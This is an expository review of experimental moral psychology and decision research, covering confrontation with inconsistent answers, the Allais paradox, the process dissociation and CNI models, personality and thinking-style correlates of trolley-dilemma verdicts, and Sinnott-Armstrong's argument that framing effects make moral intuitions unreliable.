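Peter Singer's example of a drowning child shows how this works. Most people think you must wade into a shallow pond to save the child, even if it ruins your clothes. Many of them also think it is not wrong to keep an amount of money equal to the value of the clothes when it could save a child abroad. A questioner asks what the difference is. The person might mention distance but then agree that a child drowning far down the shore would have the same claim to help. If every proposed difference fails, the person feels pressure to judge the two cases alike. The person never has to accept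 Singer's general principle about preventing harm, or any other theory.

Someone who judges two like cases differently can become consistent by changing either verdict. They could decide, for example, that nobody has to save the child in the pond. Hardly anyone does, presumably because people are much surer about saving the child than about giving money. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects that fit this pattern, since judging the push first changed ratings of the switch more than judging the switch first changed ratings of the push.

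Horne's experiments test a conflict between a case and a principle, so they are only indirect evidence for consistency reasoning. The experiments in *Fallible but improvable* are more direct evidence, because participants who had to consider whether their answers to paired cases were consistent tended to make those answers more similar. But consistency reasoning depends on people not finding a relevant difference between the cases. The Swedish participants who defended reversed answers show how easily people can find an argument when they need one, so people who avoid the conflict by naming a difference may not have relied on it when they first answered.

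### Choices between gambles

Researchers have studied confrontation most exactly with choices about risk, because formal rules settle which choices conflict. A well-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose somebody draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
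| Gamble C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B but D to C. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. According to the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage defended, tickets that pay the same under both options should not affect the choice. The two choices are identical on the remaining tickets, so someone who picks A should also pick C. Savage made the inconsistent choices when Allais presented him with such a problem, and later decided that he had made an error. Allais thought the choices reasonable because A is the only gamble with a certain payoff.

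Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put the dispute to 29 people in 1974. Participants made their choices, read an argument against those choices, and then chose again. Most still violated the principle. The choices were hypothetical and the group was small, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, report that Humphrey and Kruse later confirmed the finding with real payments.

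In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment with 147 people, the share who violated the principle was about 41% both before and after they read an argument, but many individuals switched. Of those who began by violating it, 53% switched after reading Savage's argument. Of those who began by following it, 36% switched to Allais's pattern after reading his argument. If the researchers had presented only Savage's argument, they might have concluded that about half of the violators had recognised a mistake. Someone asking moral questions risks the same error if they argue for only one way of resolving a conflict.

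In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement and presented the same choice in different forms. One version might describe a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance, and another a single 25% chance. The researchers later put a student's two answers on one screen and, without giving any arguments, asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both or differently. Students could keep both answers, change one or change both.

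The researchers also showed students many pairs of answers that were consistent. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the consistent ones, so they were not changing answers just because they had been asked about them. The share of possible inconsistencies fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session.

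The consistent pairs are a weaker check on compliance, because a student who suspects that the researcher wants matching answers will leave matching pairs alone and change the others, as these students did. Better evidence against compliance comes from the rule that a person should make the same choice whether or not the screen also shows what could have happened earlier but did not. Violations of this rule did not decline at all, which would be odd if the students were making everything match to please the researchers.

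### Rules that people choose for themselves

In those experiments the researchers decided which answers ought to match. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first found out which rules people wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, could make a choice themselves or let a rule make it for them, with real money at stake. Under one of the six rules, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C. Under another, people should choose the same way whenever the same choice comes up.

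Participants selected these rules about 85% of the time. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, for instance that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Participants selected the opposites only about 11% of the time, so they were not accepting every rule they saw.

Choosing a rule did not make people follow it. Those who had selected a rule broke it in 30% of the relevant choices, compared with 24% among those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then showed participants each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices, and let them drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do nothing. A later online experiment with 500 people tested only independence (a rule closely related to the sure-thing principle) and its opposite.

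| Rule that the choices broke | Number of conflicts | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed the choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

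The laboratory results suggest that people often saw their choices as mistakes by a standard they accepted. The online results raise doubts about this, because people changed their choices to fit the opposite of independence just as often as they did to fit independence. Some probably misunderstood the rules, and others may have deferred to any rule they had selected. Participants who scored below average on a set of tricky reasoning questions were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop the rule, while those with higher scores did each about equally often. The lower scorers may have valued the rule more, but deference seems at least as likely an explanation.

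The results also depend on the rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data and, for only two of the six rules, found good evidence that people treat violations as mistakes. One is the rule about A, B and C. The other says that if you would choose tea from a menu of tea, coffee and milk, you should still choose tea when milk is unavailable. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the menu rule, with a smaller effect.

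Bayle and colleagues suggest that people find violations of the more complicated rules hard to recognise. That may be right, but some rules also had too few conflicts for a useful comparison. Participants who broke the rule about choosing the same way each time changed their choices to fit it in 79% of 52 conflicts, but only seven conflicts involved the opposite rule. The 79% is still interesting for moral research because it suggests that people may regard giving different answers to the same question as a mistake once they see it.

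Herweg and colleagues suspected that offering absurd opposites had made the standard rules look more attractive. They left the opposites out, let participants revisit all their choices, and used gambles that gave people a reason to break a rule. In one pair, a single random draw determined what both gambles paid. The first gamble offered a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9. The second offered the same chance of €30 but a 38% chance of €9, so the first looks better. But whenever the second paid €30, the first paid nothing, and someone who chose the first might bitterly regret it.

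About 70% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify clearly were intentional, meaning that the person kept their choices and declined the rule in the end. Their gambles differed from Nielsen and Rehbeck's, and each team had picked gambles likely to produce violations, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Together they show that how often people call their inconsistencies mistakes depends heavily on whether they have a good reason for them.

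### What carries over to moral judgments

The percentages from these experiments are probably a poor guide to people's moral judgments, but the methods are useful. Someone asking about morals can ask people which principles they accept before showing them any conflict, let them keep both answers, and include pairs that do not conflict. The finding that people break rules they have just chosen probably applies to morals too. People who accept "save the greater number" but reject the push are an example.

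Showing that two moral answers conflict is much harder. A 50% chance of a 50% chance is a 25% chance regardless of anyone's values, but people dispute whether pushing a man in front of a trolley is morally like turning the trolley. People may also resolve moral conflicts differently. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices far more often than they dropped the rule, whereas in moral cases people may hold the verdict more firmly than the principle. Few people would start approving of the transplant just to keep a general principle about saving lives.

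Accepting a moral principle in a survey also has no consequences for the participant. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, a rule could determine how much money a participant took home, which gave people a reason to consider it carefully. Researchers could create a similar incentive by letting people choose a rule for dividing a real donation between charities, but not by paying them for verdicts about trolleys. People may also be more reluctant to change a moral view than a choice between gambles. Horne and colleagues suggest that someone with a strong conviction, especially one expressed in public, may deny that a conflicting case bears on it.

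Some people may see the conflict and find nothing wrong with it. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, report that people often consider it reasonable to respond differently to two descriptions of the same outcome, and that arguments for and against this view hardly change their minds. One possible justification is that their values do not settle the choice. Suppose a person thinks that killing somebody directly could be right if it saved enough people, and that "enough" is somewhere between 10 and 50. This person might say yes to a case that saves 30 on one occasion and no on another. Neither answer conflicts with the person's values, so pointing out the difference does not reveal a mistake.

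### Conviction and compliance

Social pressure can change moral answers even when nobody mentions a conflict. In an experiment reported in *The Comparative Influence of Majority and Expert Opinion* (1921), Moore asked 95 people which trait was more offensive in each of 18 pairs, such as disloyalty to friends and cheating on an examination. When they answered the same questions two days later, they reversed 10.3% of their judgments.

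About two and a half months later, Moore collected a new set of answers. Two days after that, he repeated the questions, this time telling people which trait the majority had chosen. When people had disagreed with the majority, they switched to its side 50.1% of the time. After another two days, Moore told them an expert's opinion instead, and they switched to agree with the expert in 47.8% of the cases where they had disagreed.

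Moore concluded that people were about five times as likely to reverse a moral judgment to agree with the majority as they were by chance. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the 10.3% chance rate is an average over all answers, while only people who had given the minority answer could switch to the majority. If everyone had a 90% chance of giving the majority answer each time, those who happened to give the minority answer would switch 90% of the time without any pressure. But this cannot easily explain the result for experts, because about half of the expert opinions contradicted what Moore had earlier presented as the majority view. So a single sentence about what other people thought had at least some real influence.

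The same problem affects any study that selects people because their answers conflict. Suppose people would normally judge two cases alike, but each answer has a 10% chance of being a slip. Then 18% of people will give conflicting answers. If the researcher asks those people both questions again without mentioning the conflict, 82% of them will give matching answers. A researcher who had pointed out the conflict might mistakenly conclude that doing so produced all of the matching answers.

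To measure the effect of telling people that their answers conflict, researchers need a control group whose answers also conflict but who answer both questions again without being told. If 60% of the people who were told and 45% of the control group now give matching answers, telling people raised the rate by about 15 percentage points. Random assignment is important because people who agree to discuss their inconsistencies may be unusually willing to revise them.

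This control accounts for chance changes but not compliance, because only the confronted group has learned what the researcher is interested in. To reduce compliance, researchers can use neutral wording, show both answers on the screen, ask whether the person wants to change either, and make keeping them as easy as changing them. But showing the answers side by side still suggests that something is wrong with them.

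A stronger test adapts Piaget's check for suggested answers. The researcher could tell half the participants, chosen at random, that many people consider the two cases alike, and tell the other half that many people see an important difference. If each group moves toward the view it heard, much of the movement is social influence. If both groups mostly resolve the conflict the same way, their own views are the more likely explanation.

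A delayed retest then shows whether the change lasts. Horne and colleagues waited six hours, which is long enough to rule out a passing mood but little else. Rokeach waited months, and his best evidence came from a request that seemed to have nothing to do with the study. In a moral interview, somebody else could ask the later questions, mix them with unrelated ones and include a new case that the first conversation didn't cover. Remembering what they said about the footbridge won't give people a prepared answer to the new case, but if their view has changed, they should judge it differently from the control group. A change that has disappeared is harder to interpret, since the person may have been sincere at the time and later forgotten the argument.

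## Relating answers to abstraction, imagination and temperament

People disagree about the same dilemma, and some of these differences persist, as a person's average answer across several dilemmas is fairly stable. Sharp used such differences to sort his students into types. Later psychologists looked for traits that might explain them, such as callousness or a habit of careful thinking. They also tested whether people judge differently when they picture the harm vividly than when they think about it in the abstract. Much of this research uses sacrificial dilemmas, and its main difficulty is that a verdict on such a dilemma can have several causes.

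### What a refusal can mean

Suppose three people refuse to push the man off the footbridge. Ana cares a great deal about the five people on the track but believes one must never sacrifice a person for others. Ben objects only mildly to killing, but he cares little how many people the trolley hits. Carl dislikes intervening in anything and would have stood still whatever was at stake. Researchers who only count verdicts would call all three deontological, although only Ana follows a firm moral rule. A decision to push is just as ambiguous, because it could come from concern for the five or from indifference to the man.

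Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, trace the ambiguity to two features of the usual dilemmas. Choosing the better outcome always means breaking the rule, and keeping the rule always means doing nothing. In their variant of the footbridge case, which changes the second feature, the man is about to fall in front of the trolley. His body would stop it, but you could grab his arm. You now have to act to fulfill the duty to protect him, and the five survive only if you do nothing. Presumably, Ana would grab his arm and Carl would do nothing.

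### Process dissociation

Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, addressed the first problem with process dissociation, a technique from memory research. Each story has two versions. In the incongruent version, breaking a moral rule leads to a better outcome. For example, a time traveller could prevent the Second World War by killing the young Hitler. In the congruent version, breaking the same rule brings too little benefit. The killing would prevent only a kidnapping for ransom, so both the rule and concern for outcomes count against it.

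The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability *U*. The person then rejects the harm in the congruent version and accepts it in the incongruent one. If outcomes do not decide the answer, the rule against harm decides it with probability *D*, and the person rejects the harm in both versions. If neither decides, the person accepts the harm in both. This gives two equations:

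rate of rejecting congruent harm = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*

rate of rejecting incongruent harm = (1 − *U*)*D*

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *U*, and dividing the second by (1 − *U*) gives *D*:

*U* = congruent rate − incongruent rate

*D* = incongruent rate / (1 − *U*)

Suppose one person rejects the harm in 90% of congruent stories and 60% of incongruent ones. *U* is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and *D* is 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86. A second person also rejects the harm in 60% of incongruent stories, but in only 65% of congruent ones. *U* is then 0.05 and *D* is about 0.63, so both inclinations are weaker than the first person's. An ordinary study, which uses only incongruent stories, would give these two people the same score.

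Measuring *U* and *D* separately can reveal relationships that are unclear from verdicts alone. In Conway's thesis, *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, people who considered being moral an important part of who they are scored higher on both. This was hard to see in their verdicts because the two inclinations push in opposite directions.

The scores are much less dependable for describing an individual. In *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020) gave nine pairs of stories to 1,010 people. On average, people rejected 76% of the congruent harms and 43% of the incongruent ones, which is the expected pattern. The researchers then repeatedly split the nine pairs at random into two sets and calculated everyone's scores from each. If the scores captured a general inclination, people with a high *U* on one set should have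 had a high *U* on the other. After they corrected for the small number of stories in each set, the average correlation was only 0.30 for *U* and 0.33 for *D*.

One reason is that the stories differ so much. In one pair, 93% of people rejected both versions, while in a pair about abortion, 74% accepted both. Under the formula, accepting an abortion is evidence of a weak rule against harm, just as accepting a murder is, but many people who accept abortion don't think any rule forbids it.

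Such noisy scores make real relationships look smaller. If a perfectly measured trait truly correlated with *U* at 0.30, and *U* had a reliability (in the measurement sense) of 0.30, the expected correlation in a study would be 0.30 times the square root of 0.30, or about 0.16. A small study could easily miss a correlation of that size, so a report that some trait is unrelated to *U* is weak evidence that no relationship exists.

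Kunnari and colleagues also fed random answers into the formulas. Although these answers reflected no moral inclinations, the ordinary score for rejecting incongruent harm correlated at −0.71 with *U* and 0.68 with *D*. Earlier researchers had cited similar correlations as evidence that ordinary verdicts mix two processes. Such correlations cannot support that conclusion, because they arise from using the same answers to calculate all three scores.

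### The CNI model

Process dissociation would still give Carl a high *D*, because in all its stories avoiding harm means doing nothing. In *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017), Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues added a third score to deal with this. Their CNI model (consequences, norms, inaction) needs four versions of each story.

In one story, you run a hospital where a foreign student has a contagious virus. In two of the story's four versions, you must decide whether to give her the only drug that can stop the virus from spreading, which would kill her because she has an immune deficiency. The virus is deadly to children and the elderly in one of these versions and only causes stomach cramps in the other. In the remaining two versions, she will die of the virus unless you take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment, which may spread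 the infection. The virus is again either deadly to others or merely unpleasant. A rule against killing forbids giving the drug, while a duty to save lives requires sending her home.

The model assumes that consequences decide the answer with probability *C*. If they do not, the moral rule decides it with probability *N*. If neither does, the person chooses to do nothing with probability *I*, so an *I* of 0.5 means no general preference. Writing *R* for (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*), the expected rates of acting are:

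| Version | Expected rate of acting |
|---|---|
| Rule forbids acting, benefits outweigh costs | *C* + *R* |
| Rule forbids acting, costs outweigh benefits | *R* |
| Rule requires acting, benefits outweigh costs | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + *R* |
| Rule requires acting, costs outweigh benefits | (1 − *C*)*N* + *R* |

*C* is how much more often someone acts when the benefits outweigh the costs than when they don't. The first two rows are the kind of story process dissociation uses. If the model is right, applying the older formulas to them gives *U* = *C* and *D* = *N* + (1 − *N*)*I*. *D* therefore combines respect for a rule with reluctance to act, which the CNI model separates.

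Luke and Gawronski tested the stability of these scores on 195 Americans. As Gawronski and Ng report, the test-retest correlations over a month were 0.81 for *C*, 0.84 for *N* and 0.41 for *I*. The first two are higher than the 0.66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for single dilemmas over a week, which would be expected because the scores combine many answers.

The month-apart correlations for *C* and *N* were also somewhat higher than the agreement among the stories within one session, which was about 0.7 for *C* and 0.75 for *N* on a standard index. This may be because people have lasting reactions to particular stories as well as general inclinations. If so, a different set of stories could noticeably change a person's score. The *I* score was the least consistent, both over the month and among the stories, so researchers should be especially careful about describing an individual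 as reluctant to act.

When researchers ask what people would do, rather than what is acceptable, people are less sensitive to norms (pooled difference expressed as a correlation, r = −0.15) and more inclined to do nothing (r = 0.22). These two changes partly cancel out in ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, which may be why earlier comparisons of judgments with intended actions gave inconsistent results.

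### Do people read the stories as the researchers intended?

Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin objected that participants often disagree with the researchers about what a story involves. They asked people whether any rule favoured one of the options, and many named no rule or a different one from the one intended. In *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (2021), they argued that a trait may affect how people read an ambiguous story without affecting how much they care about rules or outcomes.

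Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, had answered that the model describes patterns of choice, whatever people were thinking. They noted that it fitted the data in 21 of their 23 published studies. But this is a weak test, because the model uses three scores to account for four rates. A good fit means only that the rule changes the rate of acting by the same amount whether the benefits are large or small, which could be true even if many participants had misread the stories.

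The researchers also checked each of their six original stories and found that one, about an abduction, was faulty. In that story, whether the rule forbade or required action made no difference to people's answers in six of eight studies, and in the other two it shifted them in the opposite direction from the one expected. Leaving the story out changed the statistical significance of only one of 24 comparisons between groups. The faulty story is therefore unlikely to have produced the main results, but this does not answer the objection about traits. Researchers could address that objection by asking each participant which rule applies and which outcome is better, then checking whether the trait still predicts verdicts among people who read the story as intended.

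### Antisocial traits

Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro gave about 200 students a set of sacrificial dilemmas for *The Mismeasure of Morals* (2011). The students also completed questionnaires measuring Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate people), the sense that life is meaningless, and psychopathic traits such as callousness. Students who scored higher on any of these accepted more sacrifices. Bartels and Pizarro concluded that psychologists should not treat utilitarian verdicts as the mark of good moral judgment, since the people most likely to give them have traits that most of us consider immoral.

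The finding seems less paradoxical once concern for outcomes and respect for rules have separate scores. Conway's process dissociation studies linked the antisocial traits to a lower *D*, not to a higher *U*. The CNI model gives a similar picture. In one experiment with 198 people, the group with low psychopathy scores had a *C* of 0.27, an *N* of 0.36 and an *I* of 0.59. The group with high scores had 0.13, 0.00 and 0.53. Putting these values into the equations gives the following rates of acting:

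| Version | Low psychopathy | High psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule forbids acting, benefits outweigh costs | 46% | 54% |
| Rule forbids acting, costs outweigh benefits | 19% | 41% |
| Rule requires acting, benefits outweigh costs | 72% | 54% |
| Rule requires acting, costs outweigh benefits | 45% | 41% |

The high-psychopathy group looks more utilitarian in the usual sacrificial dilemma (first row), but this is misleading because they cared less about the outcome as well as the rule. In the second row, where the harm was not worth it, willingness to act fell by 27 percentage points among people with low scores but by only 13 among those with high scores.

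This experiment found unusually large differences. In a companion experiment with 184 people, the groups' *C* scores were 0.25 and 0.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Gawronski and Ng pooled the available studies and estimated correlations with psychopathy of −0.15 for *C*, −0.45 for *N* and −0.16 for *I*. The link with norms (*N*) is substantial, corresponding to about 20% of the variation in scores. Several studies found no link with *C*, so it is safer to say that people with psychopathic traits are not especially concerned about the greater good than to say that they care less about it than others do.

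Inattention may explain part of the pattern. Someone who answers at random has an expected *C* and *N* of 0 and an expected *I* of 0.5, and the high-psychopathy group scored close to these values. The researchers generally use attention checks, which reduce the problem but do not catch everyone who skims.

In another study, some people judged what they themselves found acceptable and others judged what society would find acceptable. Psychopathy predicted a weaker preference for inaction only in people's own judgments, which careless reading would not easily explain. But the difference in sensitivity to consequences seemed to come mainly from how people understood society's standards. Careless reading would also produce this difference, because careless readers would miss the details whichever question they answered.

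In two German studies, Kroneisen and Heck (2020) found that people who scored high on Honesty-Humility, a trait that includes sincerity and fairness, were more sensitive to norms. All of these trait findings are correlations, so they do not show that the trait causes the verdict. Upbringing, for example, could affect both a person's honesty and the rules they respect.

### Two parts of utilitarian thinking

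Utilitarians accept harming one person to save five, but they must also give a stranger's welfare the same weight as their own, which can mean giving away a great deal of money or risking injury. Sacrificial dilemmas rarely test whether people accept this second requirement, because the person answering usually gives up nothing.

Guy Kahane and colleagues (2018) developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire with two parts, in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*. One part, on instrumental harm, asks whether it is right to harm innocent people when this is necessary to help more people. The other, on impartial beneficence, asks how much we owe to others, for example whether a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save somebody's life in an emergency.

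In the general population, agreement with impartial beneficence only weakly predicted agreement with instrumental harm. People with more empathic concern, and those who identified with all of humanity, scored higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm. Psychopathic traits were associated with higher scores on instrumental harm, and religiosity with higher scores on impartial beneficence. Among moral philosophers, however, the two parts were closely related. Perhaps philosophers see that one theory implies both, while people who have never studied it have no particular reason to combine them.

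This is a good reason not to call someone a utilitarian because of their trolley verdicts. Someone who would push the man may have no interest in helping strangers abroad, and someone who gives half their income to those strangers may refuse to push him.

Gawronski and Ng pooled six studies and found that people who scored higher on the scale's instrumental harm part tended to have lower CNI scores for sensitivity to norms, with a correlation of −0.44. Neither part of the scale clearly predicted sensitivity to consequences. The correlations were 0.06 for instrumental harm and −0.07 for impartial beneficence, and both could be due to chance.

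Gawronski and Ng take this as a sign that people's stated views about the greater good do not necessarily carry over into their choices. That may be true of instrumental harm, since the dilemmas are about that kind of harm. The result for impartial beneficence is less surprising, because few of the questions in the dilemmas require people to choose between their own interests and a stranger's. Someone who feels obliged to make large personal sacrifices therefore has little chance to show it, and asking participants for a donation would be a fairer test.

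### Thinking style

According to Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, a quick emotional reaction makes people reject the push, and slower, deliberate reasoning about harms and benefits makes them accept it. If the theory is right, people who reflect more should give more utilitarian verdicts, and distracting people should reduce such verdicts.

Researchers often measure reflection with the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Patil and colleagues (2021) found that people who did well on the test had higher utilitarian scores from process dissociation, but their deontological scores did not differ.

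Studies with the CNI model support the theory only in part. Gawronski and Ng pooled experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection with studies of people's thinking styles. More reflection went with slightly greater sensitivity to both consequences (a correlation of 0.08) and norms (0.12). The link with norms would be unexpected if respect for rules came only from quick emotion. The averages combine very different methods, such as putting people under time pressure and asking them how much they enjoy thinking.

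Experiments on distraction have given conflicting results. Conway and Gawronski found that doing another mental task while judging lowered people's *U* but did not change their *D*. In two later experiments with the CNI model, distraction instead made people more inclined to do nothing. *C* fell slightly in both, from 0.21 to 0.18 and from 0.21 to 0.17, but neither drop was statistically significant. Distraction may reduce concern for outcomes by an amount too small for these experiments to detect reliably.

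*Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Simpson, 2024) provides better evidence for the theory. People who did well on the reflection test had higher utilitarian scores both in dilemmas about sacrificing somebody else and in dilemmas about sacrificing themselves. People with higher scores of either kind also gave more to a common fund in a game. These results make it unlikely that reflective people accept sacrifices simply because they are callous.

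Simpson also told some participants to rely on reason, which raised both utilitarian scores, and did so again in a second, preregistered study. The instruction affected the answers, but these results don't quite show that reasoning caused the change, since people may associate "reason" with counting lives and take the instruction as a hint.

In three British experiments, Ng, Luke and Gawronski asked people to think about reasons for their choices before answering. They report in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* that this made people more sensitive to norms, however long they took, and had no reliable effect on their sensitivity to consequences. Perhaps a rule such as "do not kill" is the easiest reason to find and defend.

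The two results are hard to compare because the instructions and scoring differed, but they suggest that the effect of reflection on moral judgment depends on what people reflect on. This also matters for the design of interviews, because people who expect to have to justify their answers may look for reasons before they decide, and so give a different verdict than they otherwise would.

### Picturing the harm

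If emotional reactions make people reject the push, imagining the scene should strengthen the rejection. Elinor Amit and Joshua Greene tested this in three experiments, published as *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means* (2012). They first used two memory tasks, one with images and one with words, to measure whether people thought more visually or more verbally. The visual thinkers rejected more sacrifices.

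In the second experiment, some people judged dilemmas while doing a visual task meant to interfere with mental imagery. They accepted more sacrifices than people who did a verbal task or no task. In the third experiment, people reported picturing the person they would harm more than the people they would save, which may explain this result.

The second experiment is the most informative because the researchers controlled who had the visual task. Its result is the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts for distraction in general, so distraction alone cannot explain it. But the visual task could have led people to accept more sacrifices either by weakening their objection to harm or by making them less reluctant to act, and the researchers recorded only ordinary verdicts, which cannot distinguish between these effects.

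In another of Conway and Gawronski's experiments, making the harm more vivid raised *D* and left *U* unchanged. This fits Amit and Greene's explanation, although *D* does not distinguish an objection to harming someone from a general reluctance to act.

People with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images, could provide another test. When Wicken, Keogh and Pearson (2021) had them read frightening stories, their skin conductance changed much less than other readers' did, although both groups reacted similarly to frightening pictures. If imagery contributes to the footbridge verdict in the same way, people with aphantasia should be more willing to push. But the skin-conductance result concerns fear for oneself and may not extend to sympathy for a victim.

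Case writers should take these findings into account. A story that describes how the man on the footbridge looks, but mentions the five people only as a number, makes the harm easier to picture than the benefit. Giving the five names and faces too would show how much the verdict depends on this difference.

### Distance and abstraction

Construal level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, space or social relationship. In *Judging Near and Distant Virtue and Vice*, Tal Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) applied the theory to morality and proposed that people judge a distant act by general moral principles and a near one more by its particular circumstances, including any that might excuse it.

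In one experiment, participants judged offensive acts, such as a family eating its dead dog, more harshly when the acts would take place in the distant future rather than soon. A second experiment had a similar result when people were asked to take a more socially distant perspective. In another, people thought more highly of good deeds, such as adopting a disabled child, when these were further in the future.

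Later attempts to repeat the findings were much less successful. Gong and Medin (2012) obtained the opposite result. Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić (2014) ran four studies with larger samples. Two varied distance in time and showed no systematic effect. One varied social distance and replicated the original result. In the last, they tried to make people think more abstractly without mentioning distance, and those people judged offences less harshly, as Gong and Medin had found.

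So there is little reason to believe that moving a case into the future makes people judge it more severely. The effect of social distance has better support, but it could have a simpler explanation than abstraction, such as people feeling less sympathy for someone who seems remote. The reversed result in the last study is a problem for the theory, because abstract thinking was supposed to make people harsher.

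The Construal Level International Multilab Replication, a large project, was set up to test the theory's more basic claim that distance makes people think abstractly. Its experiments do not ask for moral judgments, so they cannot settle whether abstraction makes people stricter.

It is also unclear from Eyal and colleagues' account how thinking more abstractly would affect judgments about sacrificial dilemmas. "Do not kill" and "save the greater number" are both abstract principles, but they support opposite answers in the footbridge case. Amit and Greene's findings suggest that people who think more abstractly would favor saving the greater number, because an abstract description leaves less to picture. Testing this would require varying how abstractly people think about the same dilemma and measuring their sensitivity to norms and to consequences separately.

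## From inconsistent answers to conclusions about reliability

If the order of two cases can change a moral verdict, and some verdicts reverse within a week, people may have less reason to trust their verdicts than they think. How much less depends on how often verdicts change and on what a change shows about their reliability.

### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

In 2008 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that moral intuitions need outside support because they are subject to framing effects. He used "moral intuition" to mean a moral judgment that a person does not infer from other beliefs. He was arguing against moral intuitionism, the view that some of these judgments are justified without outside support. According to an intuitionist, you can be justified in believing that it is wrong to torture a child even if you have no argument for it.

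Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out the argument in four premises, which amount to the following:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, then those intuitions need support from other beliefs.
2. Where moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable.
3. In many circumstances, framing does affect people's moral intuitions.
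4. People should be aware of this.

In those circumstances, therefore, a moral intuition is justified only if the person can support it with other beliefs. "Reliable" is used here in the philosophical sense of tending to be correct.

Sinnott-Armstrong also applied the first premise to moral intuitions in general. Hermann (2017) objects to his inference that, because the overall error rate is high, every moral belief needs to be confirmed. The objection has some force. If a tenth of a doctor's diagnoses are wrong, but nearly all the mistakes concern rare diseases, the overall rate is a poor reason to doubt a diagnosis of a broken leg. Similarly, the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau replied to Sinnott-Armstrong that no change of wording would alter his own belief that it is wrong to torture and humiliate a child.

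Sinnott-Armstrong could answer that anyone who sorts safe intuitions from doubtful ones in this way is already supporting the safe ones with other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton thinks this confuses removing a doubt with supplying a reason. Learning that the light is normal removes a reason to distrust your eyes without showing that the wall is red. The distinction seems right, but it makes little practical difference to a researcher, who has to find out either way whether framing affects a verdict.

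The second premise relies on inconsistency. Suppose a person calls turning the trolley wrong when the story mentions killing one man, but would have called it permissible if the story had mentioned saving five. If the wording is morally irrelevant, one of these judgments is mistaken. As *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* points out, calling a factor irrelevant is itself a moral claim. Few moral theories count wording or order as relevant, but other cases are less clear. In one experiment, 90% of people said that "John" may kill one person to save five, but only 65% said so when the story was about "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that the switch from "John" to "you" is morally irrelevant, because people know more about their own motives and abilities than about John's.

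Demaree-Cotton's main objection is that an effect can be real and still too small to matter. If rewording a case changed one verdict in a thousand, nobody would call the verdicts unreliable. The second premise should therefore require that framing be sufficiently likely to determine the verdict. Framing determines a verdict when the person would have given an incompatible one if the framing alone had been different. The third premise then has to be that framing is likely to determine verdicts in many circumstances. Sinnott-Armstrong set no exact limit, but he considered a 45% chance of error clearly too high.

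### How many verdicts does framing change?

To estimate the likelihood, Demaree-Cotton compared the percentages in published experiments. In a 1996 study by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man named Nick sells a used car and lies to the buyer, Kathy, about a defect. People judged three versions of the case, in which Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger version came first, 88% judged it worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger, compared with 66% when the friend version came first. Demaree-Cotton concluded that order had determined 22% of these judgments and that the other 78% would have been the same either way. Across 30 statistically significant effects, most of them effects of order, an average of 80% of judgments were unchanged.

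But a difference between groups shows only the minimum share of people affected. In the car study, order could have changed as many as 46% of the judgments, if none of the 12% who would deny the difference in one order were among the 34% who would deny it in the other. The share that would stay the same is therefore between 54% and 78%. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, make a similar criticism and add that Demaree-Cotton left out many published studies.

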